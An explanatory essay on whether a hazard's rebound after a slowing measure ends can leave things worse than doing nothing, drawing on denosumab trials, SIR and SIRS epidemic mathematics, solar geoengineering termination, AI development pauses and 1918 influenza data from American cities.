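# Rebound after a measure that slows a hazard is lifted

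## What a rebound is and how to tell whether slowing made things worse

Some measures slow a hazard without removing its cause, and the hazard can return quickly when they end. Denosumab, an injection that slows bone loss in people with osteoporosis, is a rare case with an untreated comparison group. *Vertebral Fractures After Discontinuation of Denosumab* (2017) reports that trial participants had 1.2 spinal fractures per 100 person-years while on the drug. After they stopped, the rate rose to 7.1, slightly below the 8.5 among those who stopped a placebo.

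So people who stopped the drug lost its protection, but their overall fracture rate was about what it would have been without it. However, among those who broke a vertebra after stopping, 61% of the former denosumab patients broke more than one, against 39% of the former placebo patients. That gap is barely significant (p = 0.049) and comes from a post hoc analysis, but if it is real, stopping was worse than never starting for multiple fractures, even though the overall fracture rate was no higher. The same ambiguity arises in arguments about epidemic restrictions, nuclear weapons taken off alert, moratoria on a technology and proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, in all of which critics have worried that the return of the hazard could make slowing it worse than leaving it alone.

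A *slowing measure* is an action that holds a hazard back for as long as someone keeps it up, without necessarily removing its cause. *Stored hazard* is whatever persists or builds up during the measure and can be released when it ends. With denosumab, a drug that slows bone loss, the stored hazard may be a backlog of cells. *Mechanisms and management strategies for exacerbated bone loss following denosumab discontinuation* (Yang, Yang and Zeng, 2026) describes how precursors of bone-dissolving cells seem to build up during treatment and then mature rapidly once the drug wears off. That would help explain why a blood marker of bone loss then rises as much as 63% above its pre-treatment level, though most of the evidence for the backlog comes from mice.

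In the climate case, if particles in the upper atmosphere reflect sunlight while carbon dioxide keeps accumulating, they only mask the warming. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) uses the term "ecological debt" for the gap between the actual temperature and the one that the carbon already in the air would otherwise produce. For much the same reason, *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* (2021) recommends describing such warming as "suppressed" rather than "avoided".

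A *rebound* occurs when a hazard rises faster after a slowing measure ends than it did just before the measure ended. This definition is deliberately broad. If a measure stopped a hazard completely, a return to the hazard's old pace counts as a rebound, so nearly every slowing measure that worked will be followed by one unless something has removed the cause in the meantime. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. *Network-Driven Vaccination Strategies for Preventing Rebound Dynamics in Metapopulation Epidemic Control* (Castioni and Arenas, 2025) measures the height of an epidemic rebound against the level at which infections had settled before the vaccination campaign, so a return to that level does not count as a rebound. Under that definition, calling something a rebound already partly answers the question of whether slowing made things worse.

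It seems better to judge harm separately, against the *no-slowdown baseline*, the course the hazard would have taken had nobody imposed the measure. Slowing that leads to a rebound is harmful only if the outcome is worse than this baseline. Researchers can observe the baseline in a placebo group, but they usually have to reconstruct it from a model or from places that did less to slow the hazard.

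### Four ways a hazard can come back

Without any measure to slow it, a hazard that starts at level 1 and grows 50% a year reaches 2.25 after two years and 3.38 after three. Suppose instead that a measure holds it at 1 for two years and then ends abruptly.

The best outcome is a permanent reduction, in which the curve stays flat after the measure ends because something, such as a vaccine, removed the cause in the meantime. In a shift, the curve has the same shape as the baseline but sits two years to the right, because the hazard resumes growing at 50% a year from where it stopped. In a catch-up, the curve climbs steeply until it meets the baseline and then follows it. In an overshoot, it crosses the baseline and stays above it, temporarily or permanently. The table gives values for each curve, using an overshoot that leaves the hazard half a year ahead of the baseline.

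| Outcome | Year 2 | Year 2.5 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Retained delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure (baseline) | 2.25 | 2.76 | 3.38 | 5.06 | n/a |
| Permanent reduction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No limit: higher levels never arrive |
| Shift | 1 | 1.22 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 100% |
| Catch-up in six months | 1 | 2.76 | 3.38 | 5.06 | 0% |
| Overshoot | 1 | 3.38 | 4.13 | 6.20 | −25% |

The catch-up row shows why rebounds look alarming. By year 2.5 the baseline has reached 1.5^2.5, or 2.76. A hazard that starts at 1 six months earlier must grow 2.76-fold in that half year to catch up, when its normal half-year growth is 1.22-fold. This growth only returns the hazard to its old path, but anyone watching only those six months would wrongly conclude that it had become several times more vigorous.

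This is *catch-up growth*, unusually fast growth after a pause that brings the hazard back towards its earlier trend. It can happen only if the underlying potential kept growing while the measure held the hazard down. For technologies, the resulting gap is usually called an *overhang*, the difference between the capability a developer has and the capability it could quickly reach if a restriction were lifted. In the example, the overhang at the end of year two is a factor of 2.25.

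*Cruxes for overhang*, an AI Impacts essay about limits on the computing power used to train AI systems, argues that an overhang leads to fast progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and progress can then return to where it would have been. Some ways of slowing a technology also create little overhang. Making the inputs more expensive, for instance, slows the growth of the technology's potential as well as its actual progress.

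Whether a paused technology would follow the shift curve or the catch-up curve is an empirical question. The essay's answer is "somewhere in the middle", with no more precise estimate. One reason to expect a result closer to the shift curve is that developers learn and earn money from each step, so a pause also holds back some of the growth that the catch-up curve assumes.

### How much delay survives

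*Retained delay* quantifies that middle ground. It is how much later the hazard reaches a given level with the measure than without it, counting only the delay that lasts after the measure is lifted, divided by the time the measure was in force.

In the catch-up example, the retained delay depends on which hazard level matters. If the hazard grows at a steady, very high rate during its six-month sprint, it passes 1.5 at year 2.2, whereas the baseline passed that level at year 1. The delay is 1.2 years out of two, or 60%. The hazard passes 2.25 at year 2.4 instead of year 2, a delay of 0.4 years, or 20%. From 2.76 upwards the retained delay is zero, so the measure gains no time if the level that matters is 3.

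A partial catch-up leaves some delay at every level of the hazard. Suppose the hazard reaches only 1.84 by year 2.5 and then returns to growing 50% a year. This is clearly a rebound, since the hazard has grown 1.84-fold in half a year. But it stays a full year behind the baseline from then on, so 50% of the delay is retained.

### Sharper by which measure?

People who say that a hazard "came back worse" can mean at least four things: that the peak was higher, that the total harm was greater, that the rise was faster, or that people were less prepared for the rise. These criteria can lead to different conclusions, even in the toy example. The hazard never stops growing there, so it has no peak, but its level is identical to the baseline from year 2.5 onwards. It rises much faster than the baseline while catching up. Yet if harm accumulates in proportion to the hazard's level, total harm over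 the first two and a half years is 2.87 units with the measure and 4.33 without it, a reduction of about a third.

Slowing a hazard could leave people better or worse prepared, depending on how much of the preparing they can do in advance. Here they had two extra years at level 1, then only six months to pass through levels that would otherwise have taken thirty months. A hospital building wards or a laboratory developing a vaccine can use the extra years, but some preparation needs contact with the hazard at intermediate strength. AI Impacts compares two years of progress spread over two years with two years of no progress followed by the whole jump at once. It leans towards the gradual version, on the grounds that safety researchers, governments and auditors learn most when they already have stronger systems to study.

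Real data from the 1918 influenza pandemic show the same splits. American cities closed schools and banned gatherings for different lengths of time. Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, estimate that fast and strict measures cut peak mortality by 50% but cumulative excess mortality by only 24% to 34%. Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, uses much of the same data and also finds flatter peaks, measured relative to each city's average death rate. But his best estimate for total deaths is a fall of roughly 8% for a typical (one standard deviation) increase in measures, which is too noisy to distinguish from zero. Barro suggests this could be because the measures mostly delayed deaths or because each type lasted only about a month.

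When a government should act also depends on which outcome it wants to limit. *Analysis of non pharmaceutical interventions with SIR epidemic models* (Rozán, Kuperman and Bouzat, 2026) shows that, in its models, a temporary measure has to start earlier to get the lowest peak than to get the fewest infections overall. The peak matters most when a disease sends many people to hospital but kills relatively few, because hospitals may overflow. If the disease is deadly and hospitals have room for everyone, the total matters more.

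The debate over rebound from solar geoengineering is mostly about speed. If geoengineering stopped suddenly, temperatures would rise toward the level set by the carbon in the air, far faster than in ordinary warming. Hartzmark and Shue include this shock in an economic model, with a 0.5% chance each year that the programme ends for good, and still find that people are better off overall with geoengineering than without it. The result reverses when termination is very likely and does serious damage at moderate carbon levels. The model also allows a true overshoot. Cooler temperatures weaken the case for carbon taxes, so emissions rise, and the world can end up warmer after termination than it would have been without geoengineering.

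### Worse than before, or worse than doing nothing?

People often confuse "the second wave was worse than the first" with "the outcome was worse than the no-slowdown baseline." The claim about waves compares two moments on one curve, so anyone with the death records can check it. The claim about the baseline compares that curve with the one that would have occurred without the slowdown, which nobody can observe.

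St. Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City all had a second peak in weekly deaths during the 1918 pandemic, apparently because they lifted their controls too soon, according to Scientific American. But *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Bootsma and Ferguson, 2007) lists these three cities and San Francisco as having had the most effective measures in the country, which cut transmission by up to 30–50%. Of the eight cities whose death curves Barro plots, St. Louis had the mildest epidemic. A second peak requires people who escaped infection in the first, so the cities that did well early on were the most likely to have one. Ferguson told the magazine that the cities were largely "just delaying the inevitable", but he also said that such measures can prevent the extra deaths that occur when a virus spreads very fast.

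In a Swiss study of 797 patients, cited by Yang and colleagues, 4.1% of patients per year had spinal fractures after they stopped denosumab, compared with 0.75% per year during treatment. This more than fivefold increase is a good reason not to stop the drug without a replacement, but it isn't evidence that patients would have done better if they had never taken it. The placebo comparison suggests that they would not have, at least on the overall rate.

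The stronger claim, that slowing made things worse, can still be true. *After the honeymoon, the divorce* (Hollingsworth, Okamoto and Lloyd, 2020) modelled temporary measures against infections that were already circulating steadily. It divided the cases since the start of the measure by the cases expected over the same period without it. A ratio above 1 means that the measure has, so far, caused more infections than it prevented. In one run, a measure halved transmission for a year and the ratio fell towards zero. A large outbreak began about six months after the measure ended, and the ratio rose sharply to around 1.4. It stayed above 1 for roughly two years, then fluctuated as it moved back towards 1. The measure would therefore be judged very successful after one year, harmful at the height of the outbreak and close to neutral after several decades. A claim that slowing backfired needs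 to specify a time window as well as a metric.

Viral evolution can also make a rebound worse. Lamata-Otín, Arenas and colleagues (2026), in *Interplay between evolutionary and epidemic time scales*, simulated a virus that becomes more infectious as it spreads. A measure that cut transmission by 40% kept cases low while the virus went on mutating. If the measure ended too early, a more infectious strain spread through a population that was still mostly susceptible, and the peak was higher than with no measure. This happened only when the virus evolved fast enough. With a virus that did not change, longer measures never raised the peak. For the evolving virus, the peak and the total number infected followed different patterns as the measure lengthened. The peak rose and then fell, while the total went up and down several times.

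### Where rebounds come from

The simplest source of a rebound is a stock that the measure does not reduce or allows to grow, such as people who remain without immunity during epidemic restrictions, or carbon dioxide in the air while reflective particles block sunlight. This kind of rebound can happen without anyone wanting it, and in principle people can measure the stock before deciding to stop.

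Rivals can also cause a rebound without any physical build-up, by racing each other when the measure is lifted. In the feared re-alerting race between nuclear powers, for example, each side would hurry to restore its launch readiness because it expected the other to do the same. This kind of rebound depends on what each government believes about its opponent in a crisis, which is much harder to measure than a concentration of carbon dioxide.

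The remaining source of rebound is capability that people accumulate while its use is banned, such as chips and research ideas during a pause in AI development. Like a physical stock, it can be large on the day the ban ends. But somebody has to keep paying to build it up while they cannot use it, and somebody has to choose to use it afterwards.

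## Why an epidemic returns when restrictions end: the mathematics

In an epidemic the stored hazard is the people who have not yet caught the disease. The usual tool for keeping count of them is the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, which splits a population into three shares that add up to 1. S is the share who can still catch the disease, I is the share who have it and can pass it on, and R is the share who have recovered and are immune. Three equations describe how people move between the groups:

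dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Infected people (I) can infect susceptible people (S) when they meet, so the number of new infections is proportional to S times I. The transmission rate β combines how contagious the disease is with how often people meet. An infection lasts 1/γ days on average, where γ is the recovery rate. Closing schools or banning gatherings lowers β but doesn't make anybody immune.

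One infected person passes the disease to βS people a day for 1/γ days. At the start S is 1, so the total is β/γ, the basic reproduction number R0. As people recover and S shrinks, the total drops to R0 × S. Infections decline once this total is below 1, which happens when S is below 1/R0. The herd immunity threshold is therefore 1 − 1/R0. For a disease with an R0 of 3, that is 67% of the population.

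An uncontrolled epidemic continues past the threshold because infections are at their peak when the population crosses it. With an R0 of 3, about 30% of people have the disease at that moment. Each now infects fewer than one other person on average, but there are so many of them that about 94% of the population has caught the disease by the end. Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021), in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, call the infections beyond the threshold the "overshoot". This overshoot happens without any restrictions and is unrelated to a hazard overshooting the level it would have reached with no slowdown.

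Evain and Loeb (2023), in *Geometric approach for non pharmaceutical interventions in epidemiology*, compare an epidemic to a bicycle rolling into a valley. Braking for a while can limit how far the bicycle rolls up the other side, but cannot keep it from reaching the bottom. Similarly, temporary restrictions without a vaccine can at best prevent the overshoot, which they calculate as 15% of the population when R0 is 1.2, 30% when it is 2 and 23% when it is 4.

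### A quantity that restrictions can only lower

Whether restrictions can backfire in this model comes down to one expression:

V = S + I − (ln S)/R0

Suppose restrictions multiply the transmission rate by a factor b, where 1 means normal life and 0 means no transmission at all. R0 keeps its normal-life value. Adding the first two SIR equations gives a change in S + I of −γI. The logarithm term contributes bβI/R0, which equals bγI. So

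dV/dt = −(1 − b)γI

V stays constant in an uncontrolled epidemic, where b is 1. Under restrictions b is below 1, so V falls, and nothing in the model makes V rise again.

V matters because it determines what happens after restrictions end. If S is still above 1/R0, infections will climb until S reaches 1/R0. Putting that value into the formula gives

later peak = V − (1 + ln R0)/R0

When the epidemic ends, I is zero, so the share of people who never catch the disease, S∞, satisfies S∞ − (ln S∞)/R0 = V. A lower V means a lower later peak and more people who escape infection. V starts at 1 and stays there if nobody intervenes. So, with lasting immunity and an unchanged R0, a temporary measure can never push the later peak or the total number of infections above the no-slowdown baseline, even if the government times the measure badly or switches it on and off. It might, however, achieve almost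 nothing.

Evain and Loeb derive the result from what they call the energy of the epidemic, which is V rescaled so that its lowest possible value is zero. They call a measure that barely reduces this energy a "temporal shift" rather than an improvement.

If a disease has an R0 of 3, and a government lifts its restrictions when 20% of people have had the disease and almost nobody is still infectious, then S is 0.8 and V is 0.8 + 0.223/3, or 0.874. Subtracting 0.700, which is (1 + ln 3)/3, gives a later peak of about 17% of the population. In total, about 90% of people catch the disease. Infections rebound from almost none, but the peak and the total are both below the baseline.

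The table repeats the calculation for other values of S. Each row assumes that almost nobody is infectious when restrictions end.

| Share still susceptible when restrictions end | V | Later peak | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 1.000 | 30% | 94% |
| 99% | 0.993 | 29% | 94% |
| 80% | 0.874 | 17% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.731 | 3% | 79% |
| 33% | 0.700 | None | 67% |

In the 99% row, a government acts very early and stops nearly all transmission. Almost everyone is still susceptible when the restrictions end, so nearly the same epidemic follows later. Keeping the restrictions for longer delays the rebound but barely changes it. Evain and Loeb simulated the same strict measure for 20 weeks and for 60, and the rebounds were almost identical apart from their dates.

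This is the shift curve, with a retained delay of about 100%. Di Lauro and colleagues point out that it can be slightly more, because infections also need time to climb back to where they were when the restrictions began. They give the example of schools that shut after their first case of the 2009 pandemic flu and reopened with nearly as many susceptible pupils as before.

A pure delay is still valuable if a vaccine or better treatment is on the way. The V argument doesn't account for this benefit, and neither do Evain and Loeb, who ask only what restrictions can achieve if medicine never improves. On that assumption, they compare early, intensive restrictions to a "free loan" of lives that has to be repaid later.

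### Why the strictest measure can leave the largest later wave

While the measure is in place, V falls at the rate (1 − b)γI, so it falls faster when the measure is stricter or more people are infected. A very strict measure makes 1 − b large but quickly drives I towards zero, after which V hardly changes.

If people halve their contacts from the beginning of an epidemic whose R0 is 3, each case at first infects 1.5 others. If the restrictions last until this slower epidemic has burned out, about 58% of people will have caught the disease, with no more than 6% infected at once. After the restrictions end, a second wave peaks below 1% and brings the total to 74%. If people cut their contacts by 80% instead, each case infects only 0.6 others and the epidemic doesn't take off until the restrictions end. It then peaks at about 30% and infects 94% of people in total.

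So the looser measure does much better in the long run. But it requires many months of restrictions, during which more than half the population catches the disease. That would look like a terrible choice if a vaccine became available halfway through.

Several modelling groups have found that a stricter temporary restriction doesn't always leave fewer people infected in the end. In one of Evain and Loeb's comparisons, a four-week measure that cut the reproduction number to 0.8 left fewer people infected than a badly timed six-week measure that cut it to 0.7. *Optimizing time-limited non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19 outbreak control* finds that an intermediate strictness can work best because immunity builds up while the restriction is in force. Neuwirth and Gruber (2022), in *Investigation of turning points in the effectiveness of Covid-19 social distancing*, modelled Austria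 and Slovenia and found points at which less distancing began to result in fewer cumulative infections and deaths. These findings are consistent with the V result, which shows that in the SIR model any restriction is at least as good as none but doesn't imply that a stricter one is better than a looser one.

### The best single intervention and the cost of mistiming it

A government that can restrict contacts only once, and only for a few weeks, will get the fewest infections overall by starting close to the peak, because V falls fastest when many people are infected. Di Lauro and colleagues simulated a measure that blocked 80% of transmission for two infectious periods, with an R0 of 2.5. Total infections were lowest when the measure started after about 60% of people had already caught the disease. Lowering the peak requires an earlier start, and delaying infections as long as possible requires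 starting at once.

Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* that the best possible measure for lowering the peak has two phases. Restrictions first hold the number of infected people constant, so that susceptible people become infected at a steady rate. They then stop transmission completely, so that the number of infected people falls before normal life resumes. With an R0 of 3 and infections that last 14 days on average, a 28-day measure of this kind cuts the peak from about 30% of the population infected at once to under 15%. A fixed level of restriction is far easier to run and does almost as well if its strictness and starting date are right.

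Complete suppression for the whole 28 days does somewhat worse, with a peak between 15% and 20%. Making it last longer brings little further benefit. If all transmission stops when a share I of the population is infected, S stays fixed while those people recover, so V can fall by at most I. If suppression lasts until they have all recovered, the later peak is 30% minus I. Suppression that begins when 5% are infected leaves a later peak of 25%. If it begins at 15%, the later peak is also 15%, and no other starting date gives a lower overall peak. Waiting until 20% are infected would reduce the later peak to 10%, but infections would already have reached 20%.

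Morris and colleagues prove that measures timed to keep the peak as low as possible always produce two equal peaks, one during the restrictions and one afterwards. A government with this aim should therefore expect a second wave, and if none comes, it acted too late.

Timing errors greatly reduce the benefit, however. In simulations by Morris and colleagues, starting the ideal measure one week late left the peak hardly lower than with no measure at all. At the start of such an epidemic, infections grow about 2.7-fold a week, and they are still growing quickly at the best moment to intervene. Starting a week early also causes a large second wave, but that wave is smaller than the first wave that a late start allows, and an early start leaves time to correct the mistake. Morris and colleagues conclude that restrictions should be strong, early and ideally sustained. They also suggest weak, long-lasting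 measures, such as ones that lower R0 by 25%, to flatten the curve and make a timing error less harmful.

That advice sounds like the opposite of Evain and Loeb's, which is to avoid strong early measures. One of their proposals is to wait until virus levels in sewage start to fall, which shows that the population has crossed the threshold, and then to impose strict measures for a short time. The two groups agree on the equations, but Evain and Loeb mainly want to minimise total infections over an unlimited period, whereas Morris and colleagues want a low peak and assume that governments will make mistakes. When a disease is new and hospitals might overflow, acting early seems much safer, because waiting for the threshold means accepting most of the uncontrolled peak.

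Evain and Loeb also consider hospitals that can cope with 15% of the population being infected at once. Restrictions hold infections at a chosen level below 15% and end as soon as the rebound would peak at 15%. The chosen level doesn't affect the total share of people infected by the end of the epidemic, because V determines both the later peak and the total. Any policy that leaves a later peak of 15% therefore leads to the same total, about 89% if R0 is 3. The level does affect how long the restrictions last. The shortest restrictions last 7.6 weeks and start when 13.6% are infected.

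### When a rebound can be worse than doing nothing

The guarantee that restrictions cannot backfire depends on R0 staying the same and on nobody joining the population or becoming susceptible again. But seasons and new variants change R0, and births and waning immunity add susceptible people.

New susceptible people arriving at a rate F add F × (1 − 1/(R0 × S)) to the rate of change of V. This term is zero when S equals 1/R0, which is roughly where S settles when a disease circulates steadily. If a measure suppresses such a disease, S climbs above 1/R0, and each newborn or person whose immunity has lapsed then raises V. The measure itself still lowers V, but only very slightly, because few infections are left.

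Hollingsworth and colleagues, whose model of steadily circulating infections showed cumulative cases rising above the baseline after a one-year measure, found that this was no fluke. They varied R0 up to 20 and the length of a completely effective measure up to 20 years. In every case there was a later moment at which total cases since the start exceeded the baseline, typically by 20% to 60%. Avoiding this excess meant keeping the measure up for decades. It did not occur with vaccination, even when protection was fairly short-lived, because a vaccine replaces the immunity that people would have acquired by falling ill. (The resurgence of real infections after years of suppression is a separate matter, taken up later.)

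The season in which a measure ends can matter as much as its length. Hollingsworth and colleagues compared two one-year measures that ended about six months apart, using a version of the model with a yearly cycle. Cumulative cases peaked at 40% above the baseline with one measure and 70% above it with the other. The best time to stop was just after transmission passed its yearly maximum.

A measure that only delays an epidemic of a new disease can make it larger by pushing it into a season when the disease spreads more easily. If R0 is 2 in summer and 3 in winter, an uncontrolled summer wave peaks with 15% of people infected at once and eventually infects 80%, while a winter wave peaks at 30% and infects 94%. *Is increased mortality by multiple exposures to COVID-19 an overseen factor when aiming for herd immunity?* describes simulations of this effect for COVID-19. Without distancing after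 day 450, a third wave peaked before transmission reached its winter maximum. Mild distancing delayed the wave until the flu season began, which increased both infections and deaths. Cutting contacts by more than 45% kept infections low until the simulation ended on day 900.

A more transmissible variant has a similar effect. If a variant with an R0 of 5 has replaced the original when the population reopens with 80% of people susceptible, the later peak is about 32% instead of 17%, slightly above the 30% of the uncontrolled epidemic. In total, 98% of people are infected. Without restrictions, only 6% would still have been susceptible when the variant arrived, too few for another wave. This assumes that past infection protects fully against the variant and that the variant would have appeared on the same date without restrictions. The second assumption favors doing nothing, since more infections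 give a virus more chances to mutate.

### Vaccination campaigns that end while immunity wanes

Vaccination creates immunity directly, so one might expect it to be safe from rebounds. Castioni, Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *Rebound in epidemic control*, show that a temporary campaign can nevertheless lead to a higher later peak if immunity wanes. They use the SIRS model, in which the last S stands for people who become susceptible again:

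dS/dt = −βSI + δR − α

dI/dt = βSI − μI

dR/dt = μI − δR + α

Here μ is the recovery rate (γ in the SIR equations), δ is the rate at which immune people lose their immunity, and α is the share of the population vaccinated per day. α is constant during a vaccination campaign and zero before and after it.

If the disease persists, infections can be steady only when S equals μ/β, which is 1/R0. The steady share of infected people is then (δ(1 − μ/β) − α)/(μ + δ). More vaccination reduces it, and it reaches zero at the critical rate

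critical α = δ(1 − μ/β)

Castioni and Arenas use β = 0.8, μ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 in their 2025 paper, which gives an R0 of 1.6 and a herd immunity threshold of 37.5%. The critical vaccination rate is 0.01 × 0.375, or 0.00375. If these are daily rates, vaccinators must reach 0.375% of the population each day, because 37.5% of people are immune at the threshold and 1% of them lose their immunity daily.

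Below the critical rate, the disease persists at a lower level, and when the campaign ends, infections return to their old level with a small rebound. Above the critical rate, infections and natural immunity both fall towards zero, leaving the population dependent on vaccines that wear off. Castioni and Arenas set α at 0.01, well above the critical rate. If vaccination continues at that rate for long enough, almost everyone is immune, but only because the campaign keeps replacing lost immunity.

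Suppose the campaign then stops with almost nobody susceptible. After about 98 days S passes 62.5%, the level at which infections can grow again, and it keeps rising because there are still too few infections to stop it. If imported cases restart the epidemic and infections become common around day 200, S will be about 86% by then. Ignoring further waning, the V formula gives a peak of 3.7%, five times the 0.74% at which infections settle without vaccination. The highest rebounds that Castioni and Arenas simulate are also about five times the steady level.

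This is worse than the baseline in its peak, but not necessarily in other ways. In *Epidemic Extinction in a Continuous SIRS Model with Vaccination*, Brill, Silvestrin and Gonçalves (2026) simulated a vaccination campaign with one dose per person against a disease with an R0 of 1.74. The second peak was far higher than without vaccination, but the cumulative number of infections stayed lower until the disease settled down.

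Timing changes the size of the rebound. Castioni and colleagues modelled vaccination campaigns with enough vaccine for 30% of the population, varying their start and duration. Campaigns that began around the first peak led to a higher next peak than no vaccination, whatever their length. The best campaign began a few days after the first peak and flattened the next wave entirely. Vaccinating only while S was above its steady level reduced the next peak across a wide range of starting dates.

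In a more detailed COVID-19 model with age groups, most of the simulated vaccination campaigns raised the second peak. The campaigns that prevented the most deaths were fast, prioritized old people and started before the first peak, but they did little to lower the second. Slower campaigns that started well after the first peak lowered the second more but allowed more deaths. Lowering the second peak is therefore a poor reason to delay vaccinating old people during a deadly wave.

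Castioni and Arenas extend the analysis to a network of connected places. The condition for a large rebound is then R0(A_red) < 1, where A_red is the reduced network through which the disease can still spread during the campaign, and R0(A_red) is the reproduction number on that network. Under this condition the disease cannot sustain itself anywhere, so infections collapse and susceptible people accumulate once vaccination stops. If R0(A_red) is above 1, the disease keeps circulating and the system stays closer to its usual balance.

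Vaccinating different places at different times removes the rebound in the simulations. Immunity then doesn't lapse everywhere at once, and infections arriving from elsewhere can start to spread before a large pool of susceptible people has built up. Real campaigns also reach regions and age groups at different times, which may help explain why such rebounds rarely appear in real data.

### What these models leave out

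SIR and SIRS equations allow fractional numbers of people, so infections can fall to a thousandth of a person and then rise again. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Social Distancing Interventions* points out that such models always predict a rebound if any infection remains when restrictions end. The study avoids this by setting infections to zero whenever they fall below one person. Brill and colleagues give an example with 10,000 people, in which infections fall below one person and then rise to a large second peak that couldn't happen in reality.

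The vaccination example above has the same problem. The number of infections would shrink about a billionfold in the 98 days before it can grow again. In a real city the disease would have died out long before then, and infections could rebound only if someone brought it back.

The equations also assume that everyone mixes equally. But people with the most contacts tend to catch the disease early, and once they are immune it spreads more slowly. Evain and Loeb note that using the initial R0 therefore overstates how many people will eventually be infected. People also mix less between communities than within them. Di Lauro and colleagues simulated nine loosely connected communities, in which an uncontrolled epidemic infected about 75% of people. This fell to 63% when each community acted at the right point in its own epidemic. Acting simultaneously helped much less, because the wave had already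 passed in some communities and had not yet begun in others.

The most problematic omission is behaviour. In *Conditions for a Second Wave of COVID-19*, Pedro, Ndjomatchoua and colleagues (2020) modelled school and workplace closures that last only while at least half the population supports them. Support grows with infections and shrinks as economic losses mount. In one run, support passed 50% by day 80 and the closures ended by day 160. When infections rose again, support recovered too slowly to prevent a second wave, which peaked around day 240 and was higher than the first. Second waves tended to be higher than first waves when closures cut transmission by more than 40% and R0 was below 2.4. This result compares the two waves with each other, not with an epidemic that had no closures.

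But voluntary caution weakens the V guarantee, because the guarantee compares restrictions with an epidemic in which nobody reacts. Evain and Loeb cite evidence that, in one sample, most of the fall in mobility came before lockdowns. If people choose to stay at home when infections are high, they do so when it lowers V the most. An early closure that exhausts their willingness to stay at home before the peak could, in principle, cause more infections in the long run than no closure.

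## What happened when COVID-19 and 1918 influenza restrictions were lifted

American cities in 1918 provide the best natural test of whether lifting restrictions can undo their benefit. The same virus reached dozens of cities within a few weeks of each other, and those cities restricted contact for very different lengths of time. The data on COVID-19 are much better, but countries differed so much in population age, geography and vaccination that comparisons between them are harder to interpret.

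### Second peaks in American cities

*Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic* (Markel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007) lists the dates on which 43 cities closed schools, banned gatherings and isolated the sick. It also counts deaths from influenza and pneumonia above the pre-pandemic norm over 24 weeks, which came to about 500 per 100,000 people. Most cities combined school closures with a ban on gatherings, typically for only four weeks.

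Cities that acted early, relative to when their deaths took off, had a median first peak of 68 deaths per 100,000 a week, compared with 126 in cities that acted late. Their median total was 451 deaths per 100,000, compared with 580. So the early cities had a 46% lower peak but only a 22% lower total.

Second peaks explain much of that difference. Markel and colleagues named 18 cities that had two peaks, and found no city whose second peak came while its first set of measures was still in force. Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch found the same pattern in 17 cities. According to CIDRAP News' *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007), cities that held down their first wave had a greater risk of a large second one after they relaxed their measures. Few cities had kept their measures for more than six weeks.

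In the city figures that Markel and colleagues published, 18 cities had two peaks. Their first peak averaged 64 deaths per 100,000 a week, about half the average of 124 in the other 25 cities. The second peak cancelled much of that early advantage, but total deaths in the two-peak cities still averaged about 20% lower, at 443 per 100,000 against 551.

| City | First measure, relative to the rise in deaths | First peak, weekly deaths per 100,000 | Named as having two peaks | Total excess deaths per 100,000 |
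|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | 6 days after | 38 | Yes | 267 |
| St. Louis | 1 day after | 30 | Yes | 358 |
| St. Paul | 35 days after | 56 | No | 413 |
| New York | 11 days before | 90 | No | 452 |
| Denver | 9 days after | 55 | Yes | 631 |
| San Francisco | 11 days after | 143 | Yes | 673 |
| Philadelphia | 8 days after | 250 | No | 748 |
| Pittsburgh | 7 days after | 131 | No | 807 |

These averages could be misleading, because most of the cities with two peaks were in the Midwest and West. The epidemic reached them later, which gave them more time to prepare, and the virus may have weakened by then. Comparing Minneapolis with St. Paul avoids this problem, since the two cities face each other across the Mississippi and reported their first cases on the same day. Minneapolis closed schools and banned gatherings in October. St. Paul stayed mostly open into November because its leaders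 thought they had the epidemic under control. Minneapolis had a second peak, but its total death rate was 35% lower than St. Paul's.

A comparison of two cities isn't conclusive, though. Grand Rapids waited until 17 days after its deaths began rising sharply to restrict contact, and it had the lowest death toll of all 43 cities. Denver restricted contact twice and still had a higher death toll than the average city with a single peak, as did four other cities with two peaks.

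Bootsma and Ferguson's study ranks San Francisco's measures among the most effective, although the city had the fifth-highest death rate of the 43 cities. The ranking compares the city with a modelled San Francisco that took no measures, so it depends on how people in the model respond to rising deaths. *A Model of Economic Activity in San Francisco During the 1918 Influenza* (2022) uses daily public transport ridership to estimate how far residents cut back their activity on their own as the danger grew. With this voluntary caution included in the baseline, the city's restrictions prevented only a small share of deaths.

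Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, made a related objection to the 1918 studies when they appeared. He told CIDRAP News that official recommendations often differ from what people do, and that nobody will ever have the details. Hatchett replied that the outcome matters more than whether the rules or private caution produced it. That is a fair answer for a mayor deciding whether to act, but it doesn't help establish what would have happened without a slowdown.

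Sydney's experience in 1919 shows the effect of lifting more clearly. The authorities closed schools and theatres and required masks after the first cases in late January. Infections stayed low, so the authorities lifted most measures on 1 March. *Quantifying social distancing arising from pandemic influenza* reports that infections then grew exponentially for just over three weeks, until 20 people died in one weekend and the authorities brought the measures back. This is good evidence that lifting caused the rise, but it doesn't show that Sydney would have done better without the first restrictions.

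### Did longer restrictions cost lives in later years?

The main evidence that the 1918 restrictions backfired comes from Chapelle's *The medium-term impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2021), which tracks deaths from all causes in the same 43 cities until 1924 and compares each city with its own earlier record. Before the pandemic, death rates in cities with long and short restrictions had followed similar trends. In October 1918, the cities with longer restrictions did better. Chapelle estimates that an average set of measures prevented roughly 1.5 deaths per 1,000 residents that month. In November and December, the cities with longer restrictions did worse, and their death rates stayed relatively high in the following years.

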